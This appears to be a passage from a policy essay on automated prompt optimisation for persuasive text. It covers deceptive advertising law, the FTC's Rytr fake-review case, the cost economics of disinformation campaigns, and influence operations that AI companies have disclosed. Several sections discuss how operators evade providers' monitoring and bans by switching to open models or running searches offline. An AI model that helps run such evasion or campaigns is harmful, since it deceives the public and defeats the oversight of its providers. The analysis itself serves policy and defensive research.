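False scarcity can also raise the score by bringing sales forward, if the score counts sales within a fixed period. In a week-long test, a false deadline can persuade someone to buy on Tuesday instead of the following Tuesday, and the optimiser would count this as an extra sale even though the shop gained nothing. This may work less often than advertisers hope, since scarcity was the one appeal where AI advertisements had no clear lead, and participants expressed some suspicion of urgent offers in their comments.

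An advertisement can mislead by leaving out a condition, even if the model makes nothing up. A line such as "new customers only" can put off people who don't qualify, so a prompt that leads the model to drop it may score higher. Pressure to be brief adds to the problem. Meta's training reward combined predicted clicks with penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model, and had no term for accuracy.

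A model asked to appeal to authority or popularity tends to invent testimonials when it has no endorsements to draw on. The Xphone experiment is a harmless example, as the phone seems to exist only in research. A real business that optimised the same appeals without supplying endorsements might get advertisements that cite invented experts and invented satisfied customers.

Amazon's reviewers found few exaggerated claims in advertisements that nobody had optimised for clicks. They checked 150,000 texts and rejected 2.79%. Overclaiming accounted for 13.92% of the rejections, or about 580 texts. The true number is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample and found that 3% of the acceptances were mistakes. The reviewers may therefore have accepted more faulty texts than they correctly rejected. The study didn't test whether the exaggerated advertisements drew more clicks.

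Refunds, complaints and a bad reputation push the other way, but they arrive late. Suppose a shop tests two descriptions of a kettle, each on 10,000 visitors. It makes £15 on each kettle that the customer keeps and loses £10 on each return. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | Honest description | Description with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles sold | 300 | 330 |
| Profit before returns | £4,500 | £4,950 |
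| Share returned | 8% | 20% |
| Profit after returns | £3,900 | £3,300 |

If the optimiser chooses a description after a week and most returns take a month, it chooses the false one and the shop loses money. Waiting for the returns would prevent the loss in this example. But the false description would still be more profitable if customers returned fewer than about 13% of the kettles sold with it, and many people don't bother to return a disappointing kettle.

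Reputation is even harder to include in a score. A bad review usually identifies the shop but not the version of the text that misled the customer, so it counts against every prompt. A seller who plans to close the business and reopen under another name can ignore reputation.

### The legal tests

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, sets out the three things the FTC must show:

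1. The business made a representation, omitted something or engaged in some other practice.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, which generally means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who actually believed the claim.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a similar test. It covers false information and presentation that is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every statement is correct. The practice must be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Leaving out important information, hiding it or expressing it unclearly also counts.

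Suppose a kettle boils one cup of water in 50 seconds but takes nearly six minutes when full. An optimised prompt produces the line "Boils in under a minute".

Under the American test, the shop's line about the kettle is a representation. A reasonable shopper would probably take it to mean more than a single cup, and speed is an obvious reason to choose one kettle over another. Its being literally true of one cup wouldn't help if most people understood it differently, so the line is very likely deceptive. It would probably fail the European test for the same reasons, since a technically correct statement can still mislead.

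Changing the line to "Boils a cup in under a minute" would fix it, but adding "one cup only" in tiny print at the bottom of the page probably wouldn't. The shop could also write "You'll fall in love with this kettle", because both systems allow exaggeration that nobody takes literally.

The European test is especially relevant to click scores because the term "transactional decision" covers more than purchases. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the term includes a decision to enter a shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance extends this to clicking on an online advertisement. A false claim that wins a click could therefore break EU law even if the customer reads the specifications and leaves.

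The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect on consumers. One is rushing customers by falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time. Since 2022, the list has included submitting false consumer reviews or paying someone else to do so. A later amendment, which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026, added vague environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" when the business can't show excellent environmental performance. An optimiser could easily add "eco-friendly" to a description of a kettle.

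### Who is liable for a falsehood nobody asked for?

The advertiser is generally responsible for a deceptive claim, whether it came from an employee, an agency or an optimiser. None of the three parts of the American test for deception involves intent, and the advertiser is the one making the claim to customers.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in a 2015 case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company. UPC had told one customer the wrong end date for the period covered by his last bill. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it was an honest mistake and affected only one person. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal also rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

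Intent and knowledge can still affect the punishment. When a business breaks one of the FTC's rules, the agency can seek civil penalties only if the business knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule banned it. An advertiser surprised by one deceptive sentence is therefore less likely to face these penalties than one that kept using a prompt after complaints.

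Optimisation could make that knowledge easier to prove, because the program may save each prompt, its outputs and their scores. If a judge model had flagged the kettle claim and the shop chose the prompt anyway because it led to more sales, those records would be evidence against the shop.

How much an advertiser can check depends on the system. Facebook's tool required advertisers to select each variation before it ran, and each advertiser created about 20 variations in ten weeks, few enough to reasonably read them all. Nobody can carefully read a new title for each of a million products. But the legal tests are no more lenient when a business chooses to publish more text than it can check.

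### Fake reviews

A US rule specifically for reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. According to the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the rule bans reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, and reviews that materially misrepresent the reviewer's experience. It also bans paying for positive or negative opinions, deceptively suppressing bad reviews and buying fake followers. Some insiders, such as managers, must disclose their connection to the business.

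MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* points out that the ban includes AI-generated reviews. If a model writes "I've used this kettle every morning for two years" and the shop publishes it as a customer's opinion, the review is fake even if the kettle is excellent. Labelling the text as AI-written raises separate questions, but the review still wouldn't come from a real customer.

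The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). If each fake review counts as one violation, 100 of them could cost up to about $5.3 million.

Enforcement has been slow compared with an optimiser like the one Firebase used, which finishes in hours. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the FTC sent its first warning letters, to ten companies, on 22 December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect. The letters relied partly on consumer complaints, which can't begin until the reviews have appeared.

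The first cases followed in 2026. In April, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that the company had offered incentives for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones and used false social media profiles. In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised local repair businesses that didn't exist and posted five-star reviews of them. The National Law Review's account of these cases doesn't mention AI, and the alleged tactics don't require it.

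### The Rytr case

It is much less clear when the maker of a writing tool is also liable for deceptive text that its customers generate. The main American example is the case of Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, including one for testimonials and reviews. The assistant was not a prompt optimiser, since it had no score to raise, but the question of liability applies to both kinds of tool.

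In one example from the FTC's September 2024 *Complaint* against Rytr, a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. Twenty-four generated more than 10,000 each, and one generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

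The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a doctrine that can make a supplier liable for helping others mislead the public. It also argued that the service was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported the case and stressed that users didn't have to enter anything about their own experience. Consumer Reports (2024) also urged the FTC to approve the settlement.

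Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In December 2024, the FTC voted 3–2 for a final order that barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

The two dissenters, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, thought the majority had read the law too broadly. Ferguson argued that the older cases mostly involved products that were deceptive in themselves, such as cotton clothes labelled as wool, or suppliers who passed on false marketing claims. A review generator has honest uses, because a real customer can ask for a first draft and correct it. If suppliers were liable for any possible bad use, he argued, makers of pencils and word processors would be too. In his view, the supplier of such a product is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive.

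In her dissenting statement, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2024) objected to using settlements to advance legal theories that a court would probably reject. Other companies read the settlements and may change their behaviour for fear of facing similar action, even though no judge has ruled on the theory.

The dissenters' view later prevailed. On 22 December 2025, the same day as the warning letters about fake reviews, the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5 and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review past orders.

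A strong factual argument supports the reversal. The original complaint didn't identify any Rytr review that anyone had published, let alone one that had misled a customer. A subscriber might have generated thousands of reviews without using any.

The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't add details to a review, as Rytr did when it put a shinier coat in a review of dog shampoo. It is also hard to see an honest reason for one subscriber to need 83,000 reviews of moving services, and Rytr had records of how many reviews its customers generated. The FTC responded that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the reviews illegally. That may be a fair criticism, but a better complaint might have used the same records to prove knowledge.

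No court has ruled on the dispute over Rytr, so a future Commission could return to the earlier view. In the 2025 order, the FTC says a toolmaker may be liable if it supplies deceptive marketing material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The reversal does not protect a business that publishes fake reviews. The EU directive also applies mainly to businesses that deal with consumers and those acting on their behalf, so a company that only sells those businesses a writing tool would normally fall outside it.

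Under the FTC's current standard, most makers of prompt optimisers face little legal risk, since the same program can improve a maths tutor or a product description. Developers who publish their code, as GEPA's did, usually can't see what score users set it to maximise. But a company that runs an optimiser on its own servers may hold its customers' prompts, scores and outputs. If those records showed a customer optimising testimonials from people who don't exist, the company would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to know about the deception.

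## How much cheaper does it make a disinformation campaign?

Prompt optimisation can halve the cost of writing and checking text if the original prompt was poor, but it probably reduces the cost of a whole campaign by a much smaller proportion. A campaign also has to set up accounts, get its material seen and keep it from being removed. Musser (2023) points out in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content.

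Prompt optimisation can't save more than the share of a campaign's budget that goes on writing and checking text. Propagandists don't publish their accounts, but if that share were 30%, halving the cost of text would save 15% of the budget, and eliminating it would save 30%.

### The cost of a usable text

A text is usable if a reviewer accepts it, perhaps after a light edit. Some fraction of a model's output fails this test because it is off-topic, repetitive or obviously fake, and the campaign still has to pay for the failures. So

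cost per usable text = (generation + review) / share that is usable

Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $0.01 to generate a text and $0.50 to have a person review it. If a quarter of the texts are usable, the campaign pays for four to get one, at a cost of $2.04. If a better prompt makes half of them usable, the cost falls to $1.02, and a $102 search for that prompt pays for itself after 100 usable texts.

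| Improvement in usable share | Cost per usable text | Texts needed to recover $102 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | $2.04 to $1.02 | 100 |
| 50% to 75% | $1.02 to $0.68 | 300 |
| 75% to 100% | $0.68 to $0.51 | 600 |

Each improvement saves less than the one before, because there are fewer failures left to remove. An optimiser therefore saves the most for someone with a bad prompt or a weak model.

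The search can cost far less than $102. The 3,050-call search for the kettle shop's prompt costs less than a dollar at current prices, so a similar search would pay for itself with the first usable text. That search used a judge model. If the campaign's own reviewers instead rated all 1,500 trial texts at $0.50 each, the ratings would cost $750, which the campaign would need about 735 texts to recover. The judge model is better value if it accepts roughly the same texts as the reviewers would.

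A judge model could also save money without any search, by discarding bad texts before a person sees them. Suppose it costs $0.01 per text and passes 90% of the usable texts and 20% of the rest. With the original prompt, a person would read only 37 or 38 of every 100 texts, and each usable one would cost about $0.92, slightly less than with the optimised prompt and no filter.

### Musser's estimate

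Musser compared the cost of having people write short social media posts with the cost of having a language model write them and a person approve them. The wages came from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post cost $0.44 on average.

For the alternative, Musser assumed that generating a post costs between $0.0006 and $0.024, and that a person can review posts two to ten times as fast as they can write them. The second range is a rough guess based on studies of programmers who use AI assistants. Musser then ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of these assumptions.

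On average, a model became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its posts were usable, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two thirds of its writing costs, though the estimate ranges from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is a lot but plausible. In the data on fake accounts that Twitter released between 2018 and 2021, accounts linked to Saudi Arabia had posted about 17 million times in total, as had those linked to Serbia, and those linked to Russia had posted about 5 million times.

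The $0.50 review cost in the table above suits longer texts, such as news articles, but is too high for posts like these, which cost less than that to write. Averaged over Musser's ranges, generating and reviewing a short post costs about $0.10, so raising the usable share from 25% to 50% would cut the cost per usable post from about $0.40 to $0.20. A $102 search would then pay for itself after about 500 usable posts. Over ten million usable posts, the better prompt would save about $2 million. If the share rose from 75% to 90% instead, it would save only about $220,000.

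Musser pointed out that reviewers can spend more time on their prompts and get more usable posts, or work faster and throw more away. Musser didn't study prompt optimisation, but an optimiser eases this trade-off because it improves the prompt without taking up the reviewers' time.

Musser also estimated the cost to propagandists when a company monitors its model and bans them. Musser assumed that regaining access after each ban would take a worker between half an hour and two hours, at an average cost of about $7. If the company catches one output in 1,000, the bans barely affect the campaign's cost. The company would have to catch about one in 25, with a 95% range from roughly one in 110 to one in eight, before it became cheaper to write the content by hand.

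That calculation assumes the propagandist has no other model to use. When a freely downloadable model does 90% as well, catching about one output in 500 is enough to make the propagandist switch to it, and stricter monitoring adds nothing further. In that case, monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, compared with up to $3.5 million when there is no such model. (The paper also gives a figure of $740,000 for two models whose posts are usable 75% and 70% of the time, but its own formula gives only about $100,000 for that case.)

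Monitoring also makes the search itself more expensive. If a company catches one output in 1,000, a search that generates 1,500 texts would lead to one or two bans, which would cost about $10. That is more than the model calls cost, but still not much of a deterrent.

### What has changed since 2023?

The price of generating text has fallen sharply. At the price Musser quotes for GPT-4, the output from the 3,050-call search would have cost about $55, not counting the input. Cheaper generation hardly affects Musser's main results, because most of the cost was labour. Even if generation had been free, a usable post would have cost only about an eighth less. But a search generates and grades thousands of texts that no person has to read, so cheaper calls reduce the cost of optimising a prompt much more than the cost of using it.

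Models have also become more reliable, which leaves less for an optimiser to fix. In one of Musser's scenarios, 85% of GPT-3.5's output was already usable. At that rate, a perfect prompt would save only nine cents per usable text in the $0.51 example.

Refusals raise the cost of a campaign because they produce no usable output. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on its earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the finished model refused two simulated influence campaigns from the start and completed almost none of the tasks. Real requests are often harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, using the same template the operator used to promote retail brands.

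Musser's prediction that propagandists would switch models looks sound. Anthropic told Axios, in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), that it had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. The example was a surveillance system in Mali rather than a propaganda campaign, but propagandists face the same choice. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan operator after finding banned users returning to its own service.

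Checking content has proved harder to automate than writing it. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, ran a shared Claude agent that could produce content without a person directing each session. Correctors and managers still reviewed the content, and a committee had to approve it. A propaganda office with that many reviewers would save little by making the writing even cheaper.

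### What real operators use models for

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explains that a 1 means the material stayed within a single community or platform, while a 6 means it triggered a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2.

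OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, reported a Russian operation that scored 5 and an Iranian one that scored 4. The table compares them with a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August and three cases from Anthropic's September report.

| Operation | What the model was used for | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, fake Latin American think tank | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, scripts for audio | Fact-checks and official denials in several cases | 5 |
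| Iran, seven fake journalists | Improving articles, pitches to editors, batches of comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russia, International Burke Institute | Promotional posts and replies, logos | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| United Arab Emirates, campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Briefings, UN testimony, profiles of politicians and journalists | Several platforms, through about 300 fake accounts | 3 |
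| MEK-linked network | Impersonating an activist, articles, animated spokespeople | Mostly its own media and accounts | 2 |
| Kenya, pro-government posts | Batches of 50 posts | No real people, as far as Anthropic could tell | 1 |

The operation with the widest reach depended less on AI text than one might expect. Its front was the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, didn't exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

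The fakes that drew official responses were few and well timed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes an audio clip that the group released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May. An employee of the state water company appeared to say in the clip that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply, and the government had to deny it. The clip's success owed more to the choice of lie and its timing than to having many versions of the wording.

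The Iranian operation got its articles into real publications, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. But the articles often drew few comments or reactions, so probably fewer people read them than the follower count suggests. The operators' own comments also attracted little attention. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

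The August case shows that a campaign can get text cheaply without a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT wrote posts to promote the site. Quality control seems to have been lax, since one related Telegram channel promised readers, in garbled English, "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

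Brandt, a former US official who worked on foreign influence, argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's infrastructure matters more than its modest reach. The institute had a website, an index of national "sovereignty" and a list of experts who had never agreed to be on it. Brandt thinks AI is speeding up such operations without completely transforming them.

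Anthropic's cases are better evidence that models save labour. In the campaign for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), one person with a chat model, working through a single account, managed the fake accounts, copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament. That work would once have needed an office of staff. Anthropic linked it to UAE officials with high confidence but couldn't confirm that the testimony or the profiles had reached their intended audiences.

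OpenAI also exposed two campaigns in June 2026 that probably came from China. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes one that posed as Americans of various backgrounds to criticise data centres. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Language models can therefore cut the cost of running accounts as well, but a better prompt for writing posts does not reduce that cost. OpenAI rated the other campaign, on technology and tariffs, at 1 and found that most of its posts had little or no visible engagement.

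Tom's Hardware quotes Google as saying that actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were also using its model to produce political satire and propaganda, both online and for printed posters. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that, as of February 2026, Google had not yet seen influence operators gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models by hostile actors in general, including hackers.

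Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) lists 3,715 YouTube channels that the company closed in a single investigation of a network linked to China. The figure doesn't show how many people watched the channels, but somebody had to create each one, so losing thousands at a time imposes costs on the network that better prompts can't reduce.

These reports should be read with some caution because the companies choose which cases to publish, rate the reach themselves, and have an interest in showing that their investigators are effective. Some of the evidence comes from operators' reports to their bosses, which are likely to exaggerate success, although OpenAI also looked for independent evidence of impact. The scale measures how far a story spread, and an official denial doesn't show that many people believed it.

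### Has anyone been caught using a prompt optimiser?

None of the cases above involves an automated, scored search over prompts. The MEK-linked network came closest. Its operators kept files of standing instructions for their agent, including lists of banned words and approved sources. They revised these files by hand over time, and there is no sign that they scored the different versions.

The same Anthropic report describes how Russian spies used an automated search to develop malware that evaded detection. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected each program and rebuilt any that were caught until they passed. Each check gave a quick yes-or-no result. A well-funded state can evidently build such a loop, so lack of skill doesn't explain why nobody has reported one for propaganda.

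One possible explanation is that providers can't see the search, because an operator can run it offline and bring them only the finished prompt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. A provider might then see only requests to grade some paragraphs, much like those from a business testing its customer emails. Even if the whole search ran on one service, a request to improve a prompt for "engagement" wouldn't reveal who planned to use the prompt or why.

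Another explanation is that operators haven't bothered. Musser doubts that propagandists always look for the cheapest method, and suggests that ease of use may influence them more than what a tool can do. Many also have no reliable score to optimise, because it is very hard to measure whether a campaign has changed anyone's political opinions, and an office that pays its staff per post has little reason to care whether it has.

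The lack of reported cases is still evidence, though weak, that automated prompt optimisation is rare in disinformation campaigns. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases it had found, and an influence operation that optimised its prompts automatically would have been a strong candidate. OpenAI could see much of the Russian operation's internal business, including wage scales and hiring and firing decisions. But an operator careful enough to run a prompt search offline would also be less likely to have ChatGPT write the staff reports.

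### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but that they will struggle without a way "to land it in front of people" credibly, LAist reported. The later cases mostly support him. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, and the two operations with the highest ratings had both placed stories this way.

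Mass-producing content has not worked well on its own. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* reports that some AI-enabled operations rely on large amounts of low-quality, provocative content and get minimal engagement. Examples include the operations researchers call "Spamouflage" and "Bad Grammar".

The sizes of the effects also support Nimmo's view. The best prompt in the British experiments made messages 27% more persuasive, which, other things being equal, has the same effect as showing the ordinary message to 27% more people. The Burke Institute's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while the largest outlet that the Iranian operation got into had nearly two million, at least 100 times as many. Only a small fraction of those followers will have seen any one article, but a sympathetic editor should still usually help an operator more than a better prompt.

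Cheap text still matters for three reasons. The first is that it can make a campaign harder to remove. Musser notes that investigators often spot fake accounts because they all post the same text, and that clumsy translations have also exposed campaigns. Fluent, varied posts therefore save money on replacing accounts, a saving not counted in the cost of a usable text. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis of accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that Russia and China were using AI to make accounts behave more like people instead of flooding the platform.

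Cheap text also lets people run campaigns they couldn't have afforded before. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) lists cost-efficiency, scale and personalisation among the benefits of AI for networks linked to China and Russia, but those countries could already pay for writers. The saving matters more to a single operator like the one in Kenya, but almost all of it comes from having a chat model, and optimising the prompt adds only a little.

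The last reason is that distribution itself often depends on text. An editor decides whether to publish an article partly based on the pitch, and people decide whether to follow an account after reading a few of its posts. If the score counted accepted pitches or new followers, an optimiser would be working on distribution directly.

The difficulty is getting enough results to learn from. The acceptance rate for the Iranian operation's pitches is unknown, but if editors accepted a fifth of them, its roughly 100 articles came from about 500 pitches over 15 months. If the operation had used all of those pitches to compare just two styles, with half in each, it could have reliably detected a difference between acceptance rates of 15% and 25%, but not a much smaller one. Some of the articles were republished copies, so the number of pitches may have been lower.

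Social media posts provide far more results, but only to someone who already has an audience. If nobody reads any of a batch of 50 posts, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which prompt was better. The operator could use a simulated audience instead, but would then be relying on invented readers to predict how real ones respond. Testing is therefore most useful to campaigns that can already reach people, such as those with a state broadcaster or a large advertising budget.

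Marketing firms that take political work are particularly well placed to do this. The Kenyan operator also worked for retail brands, and OpenAI (2025) found signs that a Russian influence operation was run by a commercial company that also made ordinary advertisements, including some for unlicensed gambling. Such a firm could refine its prompts on paid advertisements, which get plenty of clicks, and reuse them for a political client. The reports don't show any firm doing so, and a prompt refined to sell products may not help to discredit a politician.

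## What can model companies and toolmakers do?

Model companies and toolmakers can refuse openly deceptive requests, ban accounts and build honesty checks into their tools. But they can't easily tell a propagandist's prompt search from a charity's, and anyone can run the search on their own computer.

### What the inventors say

Researchers who publish prompt optimisers tend to put their warnings about misuse in a short paragraph near the end of the paper. *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning* is the bluntest, conceding that "there is no way to prevent this type of misuse". It adds that nothing about its method, adv-ICL, should make it work better for harmful purposes than for good ones.

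In adv-ICL, one model writes text and another classifies it as real or generated. The search keeps changes to the first model's prompt that make the second model less accurate, so it favours text that passes as genuine. That is useful for translation, but it would also suit fake customer reviews. However, the classifying model was an early language model, and text that fools it may not fool a person.

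*What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) repeats the warning almost word for word, which may be explained by the two papers sharing a lead author. It surveys more than 150 papers and blog posts for evidence that particular properties of a prompt improve a model's results. It found support for politeness in all six kinds of task it considered, but only one supporting source each for safety and privacy, and none for attention to societal norms.

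*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* warns that malicious users could give misleading feedback to steer the search towards harmful prompts, and leaves safeguards to future research. For persuasion, honest feedback is the bigger problem, because readers may truthfully report that they prefer a false message.

In *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe aPSF, an optimiser that divides a prompt into parts and improves one part at a time. They accept that people could use it for harm. They say users should follow platform policies and safety filters, and that any released code or prompts should come with guidelines that discourage harmful use. Guidelines might help a careless business, but a propagandist can ignore them. The team used Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as optimiser models, and anyone can download both and run them without a platform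 that enforces a policy.

### Is the optimiser model the real safeguard?

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, argue that the risk comes less from their optimiser, GRACE, than from the language model it uses to write each new prompt. To produce a prompt for an unsafe purpose, that model would have to engage with unsafe content, so the risk depends on how good its safeguards are.

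The case for relying on model refusals is strongest when requests are openly harmful. If a user asks for better instructions for lying to voters, a well-trained model can refuse, which ends the search for better prompts because nothing else is writing them. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview refused two simulated influence campaigns from the start, which suggests that this can work.

Screening requests for misuse is much weaker when each request looks like lawful persuasion. GRACE gives the optimiser model the current prompt, three successful examples and three failed ones, with an instruction to revise the prompt to fix the failures and preserve the successes. The request contains no information about who will use the prompt or why.

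The examples may not reveal much either. When Shi and colleagues tested GRACE on writing summaries, which have no single right answer, they labelled the top-scoring fifth "correct" and the bottom fifth "incorrect". If the score had measured sales, the optimiser model could have received the same two labels. It might flag an obvious lie in one of the examples, but it can't detect a false claim about battery life without the product's specification.

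The user also chooses the optimiser model. Shi and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which is free to download, and put the cost of one search at about $2.80, not counting the model's reasoning. A company that improves the safeguards on its own model can't stop people from using a different one for the search.

Prompt optimisation can also weaken a model's refusals, a separate risk that several of these papers mention.

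### Does it help to withhold the prompts?

*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that produced political messages, so the team had to think harder about what to publish. The messages were meant to answer 20 common pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a reply, and 18 simulated readers scored it from 0 to 100 and commented on it. These readers imitated real pro-Russian accounts on X, to give the replies a hostile audience. Other copies of the model summarised the comments and revised the prompt, for up to 25 rounds.

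Two human judges then compared replies from the refined and original prompts, and found the refined version more persuasive 82% of the time. The search may not account for all of the improvement, because after an earlier test the researchers had added instructions against bad grammar and incoherent metaphors to the refined prompts. The researchers also didn't check whether the replies were true. Their safety analysis measured only toxicity, insults, threats and offensive language, so it would not catch a polite falsehood.

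The project is a problem for Shi and colleagues' argument because it ran a prompt search for political persuasion on a commercial model, and the model's safeguards didn't prevent it. There was no good reason to block it, given its purpose, but Kronfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a similar setup could optimise harmful messages.

The researchers released their code and the prompts for running the experiments, but withheld the refined prompts, the full list of rhetorical techniques and the profiles used to simulate readers. They think the system adds risk mainly because it is convenient, as a cheap substitute for testing messages on an audience. Withholding some parts makes it less convenient.

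Withholding the refined prompts probably achieves little. They respond to particular pro-Russian claims, so a propagandist with a different message would need to run a new search even with access to them. With 18 simulated readers and 25 rounds, that search takes at most 450 ratings per prompt. The techniques come from earlier published research, and the paper names the combination that worked best for each goal.

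The case for withholding the profiles is stronger, because they could help someone impersonate real people. The simulated readers imitated their accounts well enough to reach 86% accuracy in a test of matching text to its author.

Keeping the refined prompts secret also prevents other researchers from reading them to see whether they encourage dishonesty, or using them to count false claims. This matters because the score didn't measure truthfulness. A possible compromise would be to share the prompts privately with researchers who agree to test them.

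### What do the companies' rules allow?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid deception, but their rules on ordinary political use differ. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban fraud, scams, spam and impersonation. They also ban political campaigning and lobbying, even when the content is true.

Anthropic had a similarly broad ban but narrowed it in September 2025. The revised policy allows political writing and policy research but forbids uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for a campaign. It also prohibits influence operations, impersonation and fake reviews.

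Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI bans fraud. It also bans impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when the purpose is to deceive. It has no general ban on campaigning.

All three companies allow ordinary advertising, so a shop can ask for a more persuasive description of a kettle. If the optimised prompt then produces a false claim that nobody intended, a rule against intentional deception may not apply. Under consumer law, however, an advertisement can be unlawfully deceptive even if nobody meant to deceive.

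OpenAI's rules for its models are looser than its rules for customers. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave, allowed them to write persuasive political content for a general audience, but not to manipulate people by exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group. A model may therefore write a speech that the customer isn't allowed to use in a campaign. To enforce its ban on campaigning, OpenAI has to look at what customers are doing, because it can't rely on the model to refuse.

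### Testing models for manipulation

Companies also need a way to measure manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation much as Jones and Bergen do.

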